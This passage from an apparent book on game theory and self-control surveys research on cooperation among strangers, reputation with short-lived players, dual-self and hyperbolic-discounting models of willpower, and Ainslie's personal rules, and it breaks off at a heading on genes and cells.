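Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, tested community enforcement with 160 students in groups of four. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid each player 25 and mutual defection paid 10, while a lone defector got 30 and the partner got 5. After each round, there was a 95 percent chance of another. Each student played five of these repeated games and was never grouped with the same person twice.

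The researchers compared four versions of the game. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

| What players could see or do | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Own encounters only, no identities** | 73.5 | 59.5 |
| **Everyone's moves, no identities** | 70.5 | 58.6 |
| **Own encounters only, no identities, but players could pay 5 to take 10 from a partner** | 84.5 | 74.2 |
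| **Everyone's moves, with identities** | 87.0 | 81.5 |

In theory, full cooperation was possible in every version. Contagion required a δ of only 0.443, or 0.25 if everyone saw every move. But in practice, seeing every move did not help unless players also knew who had made it.

Cooperation rose when players could pay to impose a loss on their partner, although a selfish player would never do so. Players who cooperated with a defector punished the defector 58 percent of the time. Those who punished were more likely to keep cooperating in the next round than those who did not, so punishment partly replaced the defection through which a collapse of cooperation spreads.

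The students' behavior only partly fit contagion. When they could see only their own encounters, a typical student became less cooperative after meeting a defector and stayed that way, but about 40 percent of choices did not fit this pattern. When identities were visible, students mostly punished those who had defected against them personally and tended to ignore what a partner had done to others. The best results therefore seem to come more from personal grudges than from community enforcement. Labels would have had little effect on these players, though an engineer could program modules to respond to labels.

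Cooperation was much lower in larger groups. Camera and Casari also ran groups of 14 in which players saw only their own encounters, and 23.6 percent of choices were cooperative. Those students played only one game, but groups of four had already reached 55.2 percent in their first two. Camera and Gioffré's formulas suggest a possible reason. A victim who cooperates once more after a first defection gives up 5 but slows the collapse of cooperation, which is worth about 4.2 to that player in a group of four and about 6.7 in a group of 14. Victims in the larger groups therefore had a reason to keep cooperating instead of punishing the defection, unless they expected an amnesty.

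## Lasting interests and passing drives

Hunger and thirst last as long as the body does, but an urge to stop work and rest may be over by evening. Can a plan to finish a thesis, which may last for years, make a deal with something so brief?

That depends on whether tomorrow's urge is the same player as today's. Suppose the plan and the urge play the same game as hunger and thirst, with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1.

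If the urge returns as the same player, it has a stake in its later episodes, and the plan can bargain with it. Whether the deal holds depends on how often the urge returns. With a daily δ of 0.9, an urge that returns every six days gives its next episode a weight of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, which is enough for mutual yielding. If it returns only once a week, the weight is 0.48 and the deal fails.

If each episode of an urge is a new player, the plan can't influence it with a reward or punishment tomorrow, because that would fall on a different urge. Today's urge therefore grabs, since grabbing gets it more no matter what the plan does.

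It is hard to tell whether a real craving is a lasting interest or a passing drive. If someone promises themselves dessert on Saturday and Tuesday's craving weakens, the craving may have a stake in Saturday. Or the promise may have strengthened the person's lasting interest in eating well. A person's successive selves fit neither description, because each acts only once but cares about the future.

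### What a short-lived player will do

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies long-lived players who face a series of short-lived ones. Each short-lived player knows what happened before, plays once, and chooses its best immediate response. In a prisoner's dilemma, every short-lived player therefore defects, and so does the long-lived player, whether both move at once or the short-lived player moves second.

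Cooperation is possible if the short-lived player moves first, because it can then be rewarded or punished before it disappears. Suppose the plan copies what the urge just did. The urge gets 3 by yielding and 1 by grabbing, so it yields. The plan could then grab and gain 2, but later urges would stop yielding, so it keeps the deal if its own δ is at least 1/2.

In other games, a deal can work even when both sides move at once. Suppose a new urge to rest arises each morning. It can wait until evening or interrupt the day's work, while the plan either keeps the evening free or fills it with more work. The table lists the plan's payoff first, using payoffs from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003).

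| | Urge waits | Urge interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan keeps the evening free** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Plan fills the evening** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the plan and an urge play only once, the plan fills the evening, because that gives it 1 more whatever the urge does, and the urge interrupts. If the game repeats every day, each urge can wait as long as the plan has kept every earlier evening free. The plan then gains 1 now by filling an evening but loses 1 on every later day, so the deal holds if its discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The urges need no patience, because waiting is already their best response when the plan keeps the evening free.

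### Two limits on the long-lived player

Fudenberg and colleagues proved a folk theorem for such games, but it covers only outcomes in which every short-lived player makes its best immediate response, even during punishments. In an earlier example, thirst kept hunger's payoff at 0 by threatening to freeze the body, which gave both drives −10 for a period. A passing thirst would never freeze the body, because it would be gone before the reward came. Hunger could therefore always get at least 1.

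The second limit concerns random choices. In the evening game, an urge will wait if the evening has at least a 1/2 probability of being free. Ideally, the plan would therefore toss a fair coin each day. Urges would still wait, and the plan would average 2.5.

A patient plan can achieve this if later urges can see the coin, but not if they see only whether each evening was free. The plan will follow the coin only if both outcomes leave it equally well off. A filled evening pays 3 and a free one pays 2, so a filled evening must lead to a future just bad enough to cancel the gain. The plan therefore averages at most 2, which it could get by always keeping the evening free. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this limit holds at every δ below 1.

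### A reputation for keeping promises

The deal to keep evenings free is not the only equilibrium. In a worse one, the plan fills every evening, every urge interrupts, and the plan's payoff is 1. A little doubt about the plan can rule out this worse equilibrium.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) assumes that the short-lived players see all past moves and think the long-lived player might be committed to one action. The most important such action is the one the long-lived player would most like to commit to, which here is keeping the evening free. If the short-lived players initially give this commitment any positive probability, a sufficiently patient long-lived player gets nearly the payoff of real commitment in every Nash equilibrium, even if it is not committed.

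Suppose the first urge thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the plan always keeps evenings free, and the plan decides to behave that way:

1. An urge interrupts only if it thinks the chance of a free evening is at most 1/2.
2. If the evening is free anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the plan is committed.
3. After six such surprises, that probability is at least 64 percent, so the next urge expects a free evening and waits.
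4. The plan therefore gets 0 on at most six days and 2 on all the others.

Even if all six bad days come first, this strategy guarantees the plan an average of at least 1.88 per day at δ = 0.99, but only 1.06 at δ = 0.9. Since this strategy is always available to the plan, no equilibrium can give it less.

It is enough for the urges to expect the next evening to be free, even if they never become certain that the plan is committed. In a part that cannot apply Bayes' rule, an expectation learned from past evenings might have the same effect.

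Doubt about a player's preferences can also protect a deal that has a known last round. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes a chain store that faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. If they know the store prefers sharing the market to fighting, cooperation unravels backward from the last round, so the store never fights and every competitor enters. But if there is a small chance that the store is a type that always fights, competitors stay out until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds does not grow with the length of the game.

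### Why a returning urge is harder to impress

A reputation may work less well when the urge is the same player each time. A patient urge might suspect that the plan will keep evenings free only until the urge starts waiting, and will then exploit it. The urge can't rule this out from free evenings on days when it interrupted, because it has never tried waiting.

Wolitzky reports an example from Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas (1997). Two patient players each get 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise, and each might be committed to that action. If the chance of commitment is small, some equilibria still give both players an average payoff near 0. So although a passing urge is harder to bargain with than a returning one, it may be easier to convince that the other side is committed.

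The long-lived player regains its advantage under some conditions, such as when it is much more patient than its opponent and the opponent sees only noisy signals of its behaviour, any of which can follow any action. The opponent then learns how the long-lived player responds to a wider range of events.

### How reputations fade

Noise causes a different problem over time. Suppose later urges see only whether the agent woke up rested each morning, which happens 90 percent of the time after a free evening and 40 percent after a filled one. Without any chance of commitment, a patient plan can average at most 1.8 in the evening game, but with such a chance, a sufficiently patient plan can expect nearly 2 from the start.

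But this advantage does not last. Cripps and colleagues (2004) proved that the short-lived players eventually recognize an uncommitted player. Play then approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that this player is uncommitted.

Suppose urges are 99 percent sure that the plan is committed, and the plan fills one evening. Even if they think an uncommitted plan would fill every evening, a tired morning lowers their confidence only to about 94 percent, so the next urge still waits. The plan gains 1 and loses almost nothing, which gives it a reason to fill an evening from time to time. Over many months, however, there are more tired mornings than a plan that always keeps evenings free would produce.

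The plan can't avoid this by resolving never to fill an evening. If the urges expected an uncommitted plan to behave exactly like a committed one, they couldn't learn from a tired morning which kind they faced. In an equilibrium where only the plan's reputation matters, filling an evening would then have no consequences, so the plan would fill it.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which covers the discounted average from the first day. At δ = 0.99, the first 100 days carry about 63 percent of the weight in that average, so a plan can do well overall and still lose its reputation later. If urges see every evening directly, a reputation can last forever, because a single filled evening reveals that the plan is not committed. A reputation can also last under noise if the behavior it is based on is what the plan would do in a one-shot equilibrium, such as filling evenings.

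Other changes can sustain reputations. Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson studied a long-lived player whose type has a small chance of changing in each period, so doubt about it never disappears. A change of job or a serious illness might create similar doubt about a person's plans. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, short-lived players have limited memories. The long-lived player exploits them whenever its remembered record is clean, and then trust slowly returns. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) examines long-lived players who can lose their positions to new ones whose types are uncertain.

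### Changing what the urge wants

A lasting interest may not need a deal if it can influence the urge directly. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) models one patient self and a series of impulsive selves that each last one period. All of them value the current period's outcome the same way, but only the patient self cares about later periods.

The patient self moves first and decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes how much the impulsive self values each available action, but it can lower both selves' current payoffs. The impulsive self then chooses the action it likes best.

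Suppose watching a film tonight is worth 10, while sleeping is worth 6 tonight and has later benefits with a present value of 7. Without self-control, the impulsive self watches the film. The patient self can use self-control to lower tonight's value of sleep to 4 and that of the film to just under 4. The impulsive self then goes to bed, and the patient self gets 4 + 7 = 11 instead of 10.

The game reduces to one decision problem in three steps:

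1. For each action, find the cheapest self-control that makes the impulsive self choose it. The loss in current payoff is the action's self-control cost, which here is 2 for sleep and 0 for the film.
2. The impulsive self's response is predictable, so the patient self in effect chooses the action and pays this cost.
3. The patient self therefore maximizes the discounted sum of current payoffs minus self-control costs.

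Fudenberg and Levine proved that every equilibrium of their game corresponds to a solution of this problem, and vice versa. They assume that enough self-control can make the impulsive self choose any action, and that very little is enough to break a tie. They also require the impulsive self to choose its best action after every history.

An impulsive self has no later periods to consider, so it can't make threats or demand a share of future gains. It affects behaviour only through how hard it is to control. The interaction between hunger and thirst is harder to solve, because each drive's best move depends on what it expects the other to do later.

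That effect can still be large. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending and saving, and the cost of self-control is γ times the immediate payoff that the impulsive self gives up. With logarithmic utility, the best share to save is δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)), where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, the person saves 90 percent each period if γ = 0 and about 82 percent if γ = 1.

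The patient self can avoid this loss by deciding in advance how much cash will be available. The current impulsive self doesn't care about tomorrow's spending, so it has no reason to resist. If the person sets the amount of cash at a bank, where there is nothing tempting to buy, they can save the full 90 percent without using self-control later.

Commitment is harder if the impulsive part cares a little about tomorrow. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives an example in which the impulsive system wants a donut and the deliberate system prefers a kale smoothie. The agent chooses the smoothie today only if the cost of control, per unit of impulsive reward given up, is at most 2. If the discount factor δ is 0.5 for the impulsive system and 0.9 for the deliberate one, the limit for a choice about tomorrow is 2 × 0.9/0.5 = 3.6. An agent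 with a control cost of 3 would therefore eat the donut today but commit to the smoothie for tomorrow.

### Cake, fruit and a seven-digit number

Fudenberg and Levine cite an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) as evidence that mental effort makes self-control harder. Participants memorized a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room. The table shows the percentage who chose cake.

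| | Two digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| **Real desserts** | 41 | 63 |
| **Photographs** | 42 | 45 |

The difference was statistically significant only for real desserts. Fudenberg and Levine explain it with a convex cost of self-control, meaning each additional unit is harder to exert than the last. If remembering a number uses the same mental resources, it makes the cake harder to resist.

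If self-control has a convex cost, a person's choice between two options can depend on a third that they don't choose. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have immediate payoffs of 0, 4 and 6, and are worth 40, 16 and 10 once later effects are included. The cost of self-control is the square of the immediate payoff given up. When only broccoli and yogurt are available, the person chooses broccoli, which is worth 24 after that cost, against 16 for yogurt. When ice cream is added, broccoli is worth only 4, yogurt 12 and ice cream 10, so the person chooses yogurt.

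- With only broccoli and yogurt available, broccoli is worth 40 − 4² = 24 and yogurt is worth 16, so the person chooses broccoli.
- With ice cream available too, broccoli is worth 40 − 6² = 4, yogurt 16 − 2² = 12 and ice cream 10, so the person chooses yogurt.

A single optimization can therefore produce choices that no fixed ranking of the desserts explains. If the cost were proportional to the payoff given up, adding ice cream would raise the cost of broccoli and yogurt equally, and the choice between them would not change.

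The experiment does not show that costs are convex. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a proportional cost that rises with memory load fits the dessert data equally well. The two explanations predict different choices if there is a third option, or if people have only a chance of getting the dessert they choose. Lowering that chance should lead more people to choose fruit if the cost is convex, but should make no difference if it is proportional. The experiment also does not show that anything like a second player exists, because a single decision process with limited resources could produce the same choices.

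In a later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (2011), Fudenberg and Levine tried to fit several experiments with one set of plausible parameter values. They could explain most of the data with an impulsive self that lasts one day. But their fit to another cognitive-load experiment, in which mental effort made people more averse to risk, was very sensitive to the exact values.

*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of tools that help people limit their use of digital devices, describes an emerging consensus that the strength of self-control depends on its expected costs and benefits. People exert more control when the reward is larger and success more likely, and less when the reward is further away. This fits a single optimization with a control cost, but it doesn't establish whether remembering a number raises that cost in the way the model assumes.

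### Selves that last a little longer

Another problem with the one-day impulsive self is that it treats everything within its day as the present and ignores everything after, while people's impatience changes gradually with delay. *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) cites data in which people required an interest rate of 132 percent to wait about a week, 94 percent to wait one month and 33 percent to wait three years.

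They therefore let each impulsive self survive to the next day with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, the self lasts five days on average, so it has some interest in what happens tomorrow. The game still reduces to a single optimization problem if the patient self can commit to a plan for the current impulsive self's lifetime.

*Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) found that the original model also reacts too strongly to small changes in timing, such as adding periods in which nobody can act. This problem disappears when the impulsive self is not completely myopic. The evidence about delay therefore favours models in which urges last a little longer than the present.

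### Overlapping generations

Parts with short lives can also make deals with one another if their lives overlap. Jacques Crémer analysed this case for organizations in 1986. A young worker cooperates with an older one because a future young worker will do the same for them when they are older.

Suppose each urge lives for two periods, and in every period a young urge and an old one play the game with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. The old urge always grabs, since it won't play again. The young urge yields, because only then can it expect the next young urge to yield to it when it is old.

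- By yielding, a young urge gets 0 now and 5 in the next period.
- By grabbing, it gets 1 now and 1 in the next period, when the new young urge grabs too.
- It yields if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, so δ must be at least 1/4.

The new young urge is willing to punish, because grabbing gives it 1 instead of 0 and doesn't count as a breach. It only needs to know whether the old urge behaved properly when young. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies how much cooperation such a single bit of memory can support. It also finds that cautious young players, who judge each move by the worst opponent they might be facing, always defect.

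With longer lives, the urges can yield to each other most of the time. Suppose each lives for ten periods, and one of the two is replaced every five periods. Each urge yields until its last period, when it grabs while its partner still yields. If both grab forever after any breach, this arrangement holds when δ is at least about 0.68. Cooperation is hardest to sustain just before an urge has to yield to a partner in its last period, because the urge's own rewards are still some way off.

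A folk theorem also exists for games with overlapping generations of players. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) credits it to Kandori (1992). Someone must always remain to reward or punish the others, but no single player needs an endless future.

When an engineer regularly replaces software modules, the timing can affect whether the modules cooperate. If two modules both know they will be replaced on the same day, cooperation between them unravels backward from that day. If the engineer staggers the replacements and passes on the record of past behaviour, each new module can reward or punish the remaining one for what it did before.

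## Successive selves and personal rules

On Monday a person decides to stay sober on Saturday, but on Saturday they have a drink. Unlike the impulsive selves in Fudenberg and Levine's model, Saturday's self cares about the future. It may sincerely want every later self to stay sober, but it acts only once and gives extra weight to its own evening.

### How preferences reverse

Standard discounting cannot produce this change of mind. If each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor δ, two rewards gain value in the same proportion as they get closer, so their ranking stays the same. The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that with any other way of discounting, preferences can change merely because time passes.

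Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, reviews evidence that people and animals discount hyperbolically:

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have either a reward of 40 or a reward of 100 that comes two days later.

| Time of choice | Value of the 40 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
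| **A week before the smaller reward** | 40/8 = 5 | 100/10 = 10 |
| **Eight hours before it** | 30 | 30 |
| **When it is available** | 40 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 |

From a week away the person prefers the 100, but in the last eight hours they prefer the 40.

Pigeons behave as if they had this problem. In a 1974 experiment, some pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. People also reverse their preferences when neither reward is close, which excitement about an imminent reward can't explain. Ainslie reports that people who would rather have $50 after one year than $100 after three often lose that preference when both payments come three years later.

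Economists often use a simpler version, which David Laibson introduced in the 1990s. It multiplies the value of everything after the present by an extra factor β, below 1, so the weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on.

This makes the deal between hunger and thirst harder to keep. Suppose both have a β of 0.5. A grab still gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period, but present bias halves the value of those losses, from 2δ/(1 − δ) to δ/(1 − δ). The deal can hold only if δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 without present bias.

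At δ = 0.6, each drive would accept a deal that started tomorrow, because a grab tomorrow would gain 0.6 and lose 0.9 at today's valuation. But a grab today gains 2 and loses only 1.5, so when tomorrow comes, the drive will want to postpone the deal again.

### Willpower as a bargain

Ainslie thinks people can overcome such reversals by choosing for a whole series of occasions at once. Suppose the choice between 40 and 100 comes up once a week for three weeks. When the first 40 is available, the three smaller rewards are worth 40 + 5 + 2.7 = 47.7 in total, and the three larger ones are worth 33.3 + 10 + 5.9 = 49.2, so a person who had to choose the same way every time would wait for the larger rewards.

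The effect occurs because hyperbolic curves are fairly flat at long delays. Ainslie compares two curves on which a single reward, ten time units away, is worth 1. If nine more rewards follow at intervals of ten units, the total value rises to 3.08 with hyperbolic discounting but only to 1.11 with exponential discounting. He concludes that Laibson's version explains willpower only in people who are already patient about the long run. This criticism is fair when δ is low, but the two drives show that a present-biased player can keep a deal if its δ is high enough.

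The bigger difficulty is that nothing forces the person to choose the same way every time. Taking the 40 today and waiting on the next two occasions is worth 55.9, more than either series, so the person has a reason to make an exception today.

Ainslie argues that people treat today's choice as a test case. Someone who gives in today expects to give in next time too, so an exception puts the whole series of larger rewards at risk. A personal rule, such as never drinking alone, defines which choices count as tests. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, he says that this gives people willpower without a separate faculty of will, and lets them live closer to temptation.

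He supports this with a thought experiment called Monterosso's problem. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Refusing it seems worthwhile only when her future smoking is in doubt, so today's choice must matter mainly as a precedent.

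If people bargain in this way, clear boundaries should help, because they leave less room for excuses. Ainslie points out that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only about 5 percent of overweight dieters keep their weight down. Smokers and drinkers can set the boundary at zero, but dieters have to eat. Other differences between food and cigarettes could also explain the gap.

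### What successive selves cannot do

A relational contract between a firm and its supplier has three features that a bargain among successive selves lacks:

- The same players meet again. Monday's self makes its choice and is then gone.
- A player that gives something up can get something back. If Monday's self stays sober, Tuesday's self enjoys the clear head and has no way to return the favour.
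- A player that cheats can suffer for it. Tuesday's self can't make Monday's drink any less enjoyable.

Ainslie accepts that later selves do not retaliate, but a lapse still changes what they expect, and therefore what they do. Monday's self cares about the rest of the week, so it has a reason to avoid setting off a series of lapses.

Suppose that drinking is worth 10 on the night and costs 20 the next day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. Tonight's self counts tomorrow's cost as 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it gains 2 by drinking. But it wants tomorrow's self to abstain, because a drink tomorrow would bring 0.4 × 10 = 4 and cost 0.32 × 20 = 6.4, a net loss of 2.4. Now suppose that after any lapse, every later self drinks:

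1. If tonight's self drinks, it gains 2 but sets off drinking on every later night. That loses it 2.4 + 1.92 + … = 12, so it abstains.
2. After a lapse, each self expects its successors to drink whatever it does. It can gain 2 by drinking and has nothing to protect, so it drinks.

The threat is credible, and the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. No self punishes another, because each one drinks for its own benefit.

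A 2025 model by de Font-Reaulx avoids the problem in a different way. In it, a person's "night" self keeps commitments that the "day" self made because doing so builds a reputation for later rounds. But the model treats the day and night selves as the same two players in every round, which makes them long-lived partners rather than successive selves, like the morning and evening selves in Hauke's example.

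### Why not start again?

After a lapse, the next self could declare a fresh start. If it and all its successors drink, it gets 2 − 12 = −10. If they all abstain, it gets 0. A self that has never seen a lapse faces the same prospects, so the next self has just as much reason to follow the rule. But if tonight's self expects a fresh start tomorrow, it will drink tonight.

This is the renegotiation problem again, with one person in place of the two parties. In 1996 Kocherlakota proposed a test called reconsideration-proofness. A plan passes if it gives the self about to choose the same value from then on after every history, and no other plan with this property gives a higher value. No self then has a reason to ignore the past and start the plan over.

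The drinking plan fails because its value is 0 before a lapse and −10 afterwards, but a milder plan passes. After a lapse, the person tosses a coin each day, drinking again on heads and resuming the rule on tails. A self whose coin lands heads gains 2 by drinking and loses 1.2 + 0.48 + … = 2 from possible drinking on later nights. Its total is 0, the same as under the unbroken rule. The first self would also lose 2 from possible later drinking, just enough to cancel its gain from lapsing.

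The punishment works, as penance between two drives does, because the player that carries it out enjoys it. Today's self dislikes the thought of tomorrow's drink, but tomorrow's self likes drinking it. People who break a diet sometimes binge for a while and then resume the diet, but nothing guarantees that their binges last as long as the plan requires.

### Selves that want the same thing

Distrust between selves can cause trouble even without present bias. Suppose all of a person's selves have the same reward function and discount the future exponentially. Each day's self can work badly, fairly or well, for a reward of 0, 1 or 2. Each self believes that if any self ever works badly or well, all later selves will work badly.

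At δ = 0.8, working fairly every day is worth 5, while working well today is worth only 2 if bad work follows forever. So every self works fairly and correctly predicts that its successors will too. Each choice is the best one given that self's beliefs, but the person gets 5 instead of the 10 that working well every day would bring.

This pattern is a Nash equilibrium, but the threat behind it is not credible. A self in the bad phase could get 2 by working well, and it believes this could not make the future any worse. No poor pattern of this kind is subgame-perfect. Let M be the largest amount by which the person's prospects can fall short of the best possible after any history. A self that works well today falls short by at most δM, since any shortfall must come in the future. If each self does at least that well, M can be no larger than δM, so M must be 0.

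People may still distrust their later selves, perhaps because they never test their beliefs. Someone who expects to waste tomorrow morning works late tonight, gets up tired and wastes the morning.

A shared identity might replace these predictions. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she is someone who doesn't drink, without calculating how drinking would affect her predictions. All her selves can recognise that rule and expect the others to follow it. This might take much less thought than working out what every later self will believe. But no theorem yet supports this conjecture, and a precise version would have to define identity and explain how it affects beliefs. Identity could also preserve a bad pattern in a person who sees herself as unreliable.

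### What a lapse reveals

Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) explains why a lapse should change expectations. In their model, people don't know how strong their will is. They discover it while resisting a craving, but later they can't recall how the craving felt, so they have to infer their willpower from what they did, as they would infer someone else's.

This also makes a fresh start harder. A self can cancel a punishment, but it can't cancel what it has learned from a lapse.

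Suppose a person faces the same choice on two evenings. Making no attempt to stay sober is worth 2, trying and then giving up is worth 5, and staying sober all evening is worth 8, which is a later benefit of 12 minus 4 for enduring the craving. Temptation distorts these values. At the start of the evening, not trying seems worth 6 instead of 2. During the craving, the 4 for enduring it feels like 5 to a strong-willed person and 8 to a weak-willed one.

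Persevering brings 12 − 5 = 7 more than giving up. On a single evening, a strong-willed person would therefore persevere and a weak-willed one would give up. With a second evening ahead, a weak-willed person has more to lose:

1. On the second evening, the person tries only if they think the chance that they are strong-willed is at least 1/3. At that point, trying is worth 8 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 6.
2. If they remember a lapse from the first evening, they know that they are weak-willed and don't try.
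3. A weak-willed person then gets 2 instead of 5. At δ = 0.9, this loss of 3 is worth 2.7 on the first evening.
4. Persevering on the first evening is therefore worth 7 + 2.7 = 9.7, which is more than the felt cost of 8.

Self-confidence matters even when actual willpower stays the same. A weak-willed person who starts out at least one-third sure of being strong-willed always perseveres on the first evening, while one who starts out 20 percent sure does so only half the time. If the less confident person always persevered, success would be no evidence of a strong will, and they would still be too doubtful to try again.

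A weak-willed person always gives in to temptation if the chance of remembering a lapse is below about 37 percent. A diary can help, but only if the person has a reason to keep it honestly. Bénabou and Tirole describe an equilibrium in which people write down their successes and leave the page blank after a lapse, because inventing a convincing success takes too much effort. They can then infer from a blank page that they lapsed.

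### Outside control and rigid rules

If strict parents force the person to stay sober on the first evening, the person learns nothing about their own will. Someone who was 20 percent confident stays at 20 percent and doesn't try on the second evening. If they had been free to drink but stayed sober, they would have tried again with a probability of about 37 percent. Bénabou and Tirole find that outside control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to those with a lot.

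The fear of looking weak to oneself can also make a rule too strict. Suppose that on one evening in ten, perhaps because of illness or bad news, resisting the craving causes 8 units of discomfort instead of 4. That is more than the benefit of 7, so even a strong-willed person would do better to give up. But if they would later take any lapse as proof of weakness, giving up would also lose them about 5.1 in future benefits. The total loss of about 12.1 outweighs the discomfort, which feels like 10 to them, so they persevere to protect their self-image. This leaves them worse off that evening, even though their will was strong all along. Bénabou and Tirole see the same pattern in misers, workaholics and people with anorexia.

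A confident person can allow exceptions if they can later tell a real excuse from an invented one. A flexible rule breaks down when they can't reliably remember the circumstances. Weak-willed people then exploit excuses, while strong-willed people become stricter with themselves because they no longer trust their excuses.

Ainslie considers imperfect memory a roundabout way to reach conclusions that follow directly from hyperbolic discounting. But hyperbolic discounting explains only why a person would want to link today's choice to later ones. Today's choice is evidence about those later choices because the person is uncertain about their own will.

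### Is there a bargain at all?

The philosopher Natalie Gold explains self-control through team reasoning. A member of a team can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" Similarly, a person can consider a choice as someone who exists over time, not only as tonight's self. In the drinking example, the person over time gains 10 from drinking and loses 0.8 × 20 = 16, so abstaining is better. No self has to threaten or predict another. But the theory has to explain why a tempted person would take this wider view when the narrower one is most attractive.

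Other philosophers start from a single agent who extends through time. Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen have argued that people stay resolute by not reconsidering their plans. A sensible planner who decided on Monday not to drink on Saturday doesn't reopen the decision every time a drink is offered. On this view, dividing the person into selves creates the problem that a bargain between them is supposed to solve.

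Ainslie objects that people sometimes reconsider a plan while facing the temptation and still keep it. They also form new resolutions while already tempted. A habit of not reconsidering can't explain either case.

Some evidence fits both accounts. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath report that abstaining that day takes little effort. Ainslie's explanation is that these smokers are so confident in their rule that temptation has no chance of succeeding. A defender of plans could reply that they no longer treat smoking on the Sabbath as a choice.

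### Choosing rewards in bundles

In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether linking choices makes people more patient. For each student, they found two amounts of money such that the student preferred the smaller amount today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger amount when both were delayed by another ten days. The students then learned that the same choice would come up five times, ten days apart. Bénabou and Tirole report the percentage who switched to the larger, later amount.

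| How students chose | Percentage who switched |
|---|---|
| **Separately each time** | 33 |
| **Separately, after a hint that the first choice was the best guide to the rest** | 46 |
| **Once for all five occasions** | 84 |

The last row supports the claim that people are more patient about a series than about a single choice. It doesn't test the bargain, because these students had no later chance to break their word. The first two rows come closer to testing it, since each student could choose differently next time. But the difference between 33 and 46 percent was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the hint about precedent had any effect.

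Ainslie and John Monterosso found in 2003 that rats also waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice determined the next three trials, so bundling can work without any idea of a personal rule. In a 2010 study by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, smokers became more patient both when they chose for a whole series and when they heard the hint about precedent. Non-smokers did not, perhaps because they were already using a similar method.

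A 2019 experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann is less encouraging. Two hundred adults did a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Beforehand, they showed little awareness that their behaviour the first time would change what they expected of themselves the second time. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they may not have seen the task as a test of their will.

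### Ainslie's critics

Ainslie restated his theory in a 2021 article that drew 26 commentaries. In one of them, *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, Ross (2021) doubts that animals' choices reveal how they value time. A bee that feeds nearby instead of flying to a richer patch may be avoiding a wasp that could be waiting there, so what looks like hyperbolic discounting could be a response to uncertainty. Ross also argues that markets, including internal ones, are unstable without good regulation. In his view, people learn rules from their society and apply them to themselves, for example by imagining a boss who gives them orders. That would give the agent something like an internal court, although the person would still need a reason to obey it.

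Another commentary, *Willpower is overrated*, questions how much willpower achieves in daily life. It cites studies in which people succeeded less than half the time they tried to resist temptation, though other studies found better results. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, points out that people can choose from many methods, such as distracting themselves, making detailed plans or setting strict rules. A theory of willpower should therefore also explain how they pick the right one for the situation.

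Sam Maglio and Hal Hershfield objected that successive selves can't be playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a future self can't retaliate. In his reply to the commentaries, Ainslie agrees but describes a game that needs no retaliation. People in a room take turns, and each either takes a dollar or adds ten cents to everyone's total, including their own. Taking the dollar earns a player 90 cents more than giving does. Giving leaves a player better off only if it leads more than nine later players to give when they otherwise wouldn't. The players care about precedent even though nobody can punish anyone who has already moved.

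Ainslie replies to Ross that animals discount hyperbolically in repeated trials with delays of only seconds, and that people do so for hypothetical rewards described as certain. He also suggests a way to look for personal rules in the brain. Frontal areas become more active when people suppress an urge. If a trusted rule reduces the need for suppression, these areas should be less active when people resist temptation by following such a rule. But an experimenter would also have to show that the temptation was equally strong with and without the rule, since a weak urge needs little suppression in either case.

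## Genes and cells: reciprocity or shared fate

A personal rule needs a person who can remember a lapse and predict what will follow from it. Genes and cells have no expectations, yet the cells of one body cooperate for decades. Repeated interaction might still explain this, since natural selection can favour a rule such as tit-for-tat in an organism that doesn't understand it. But parts may also cooperate without a deal, because they succeed or fail together.

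### Telling the two apart

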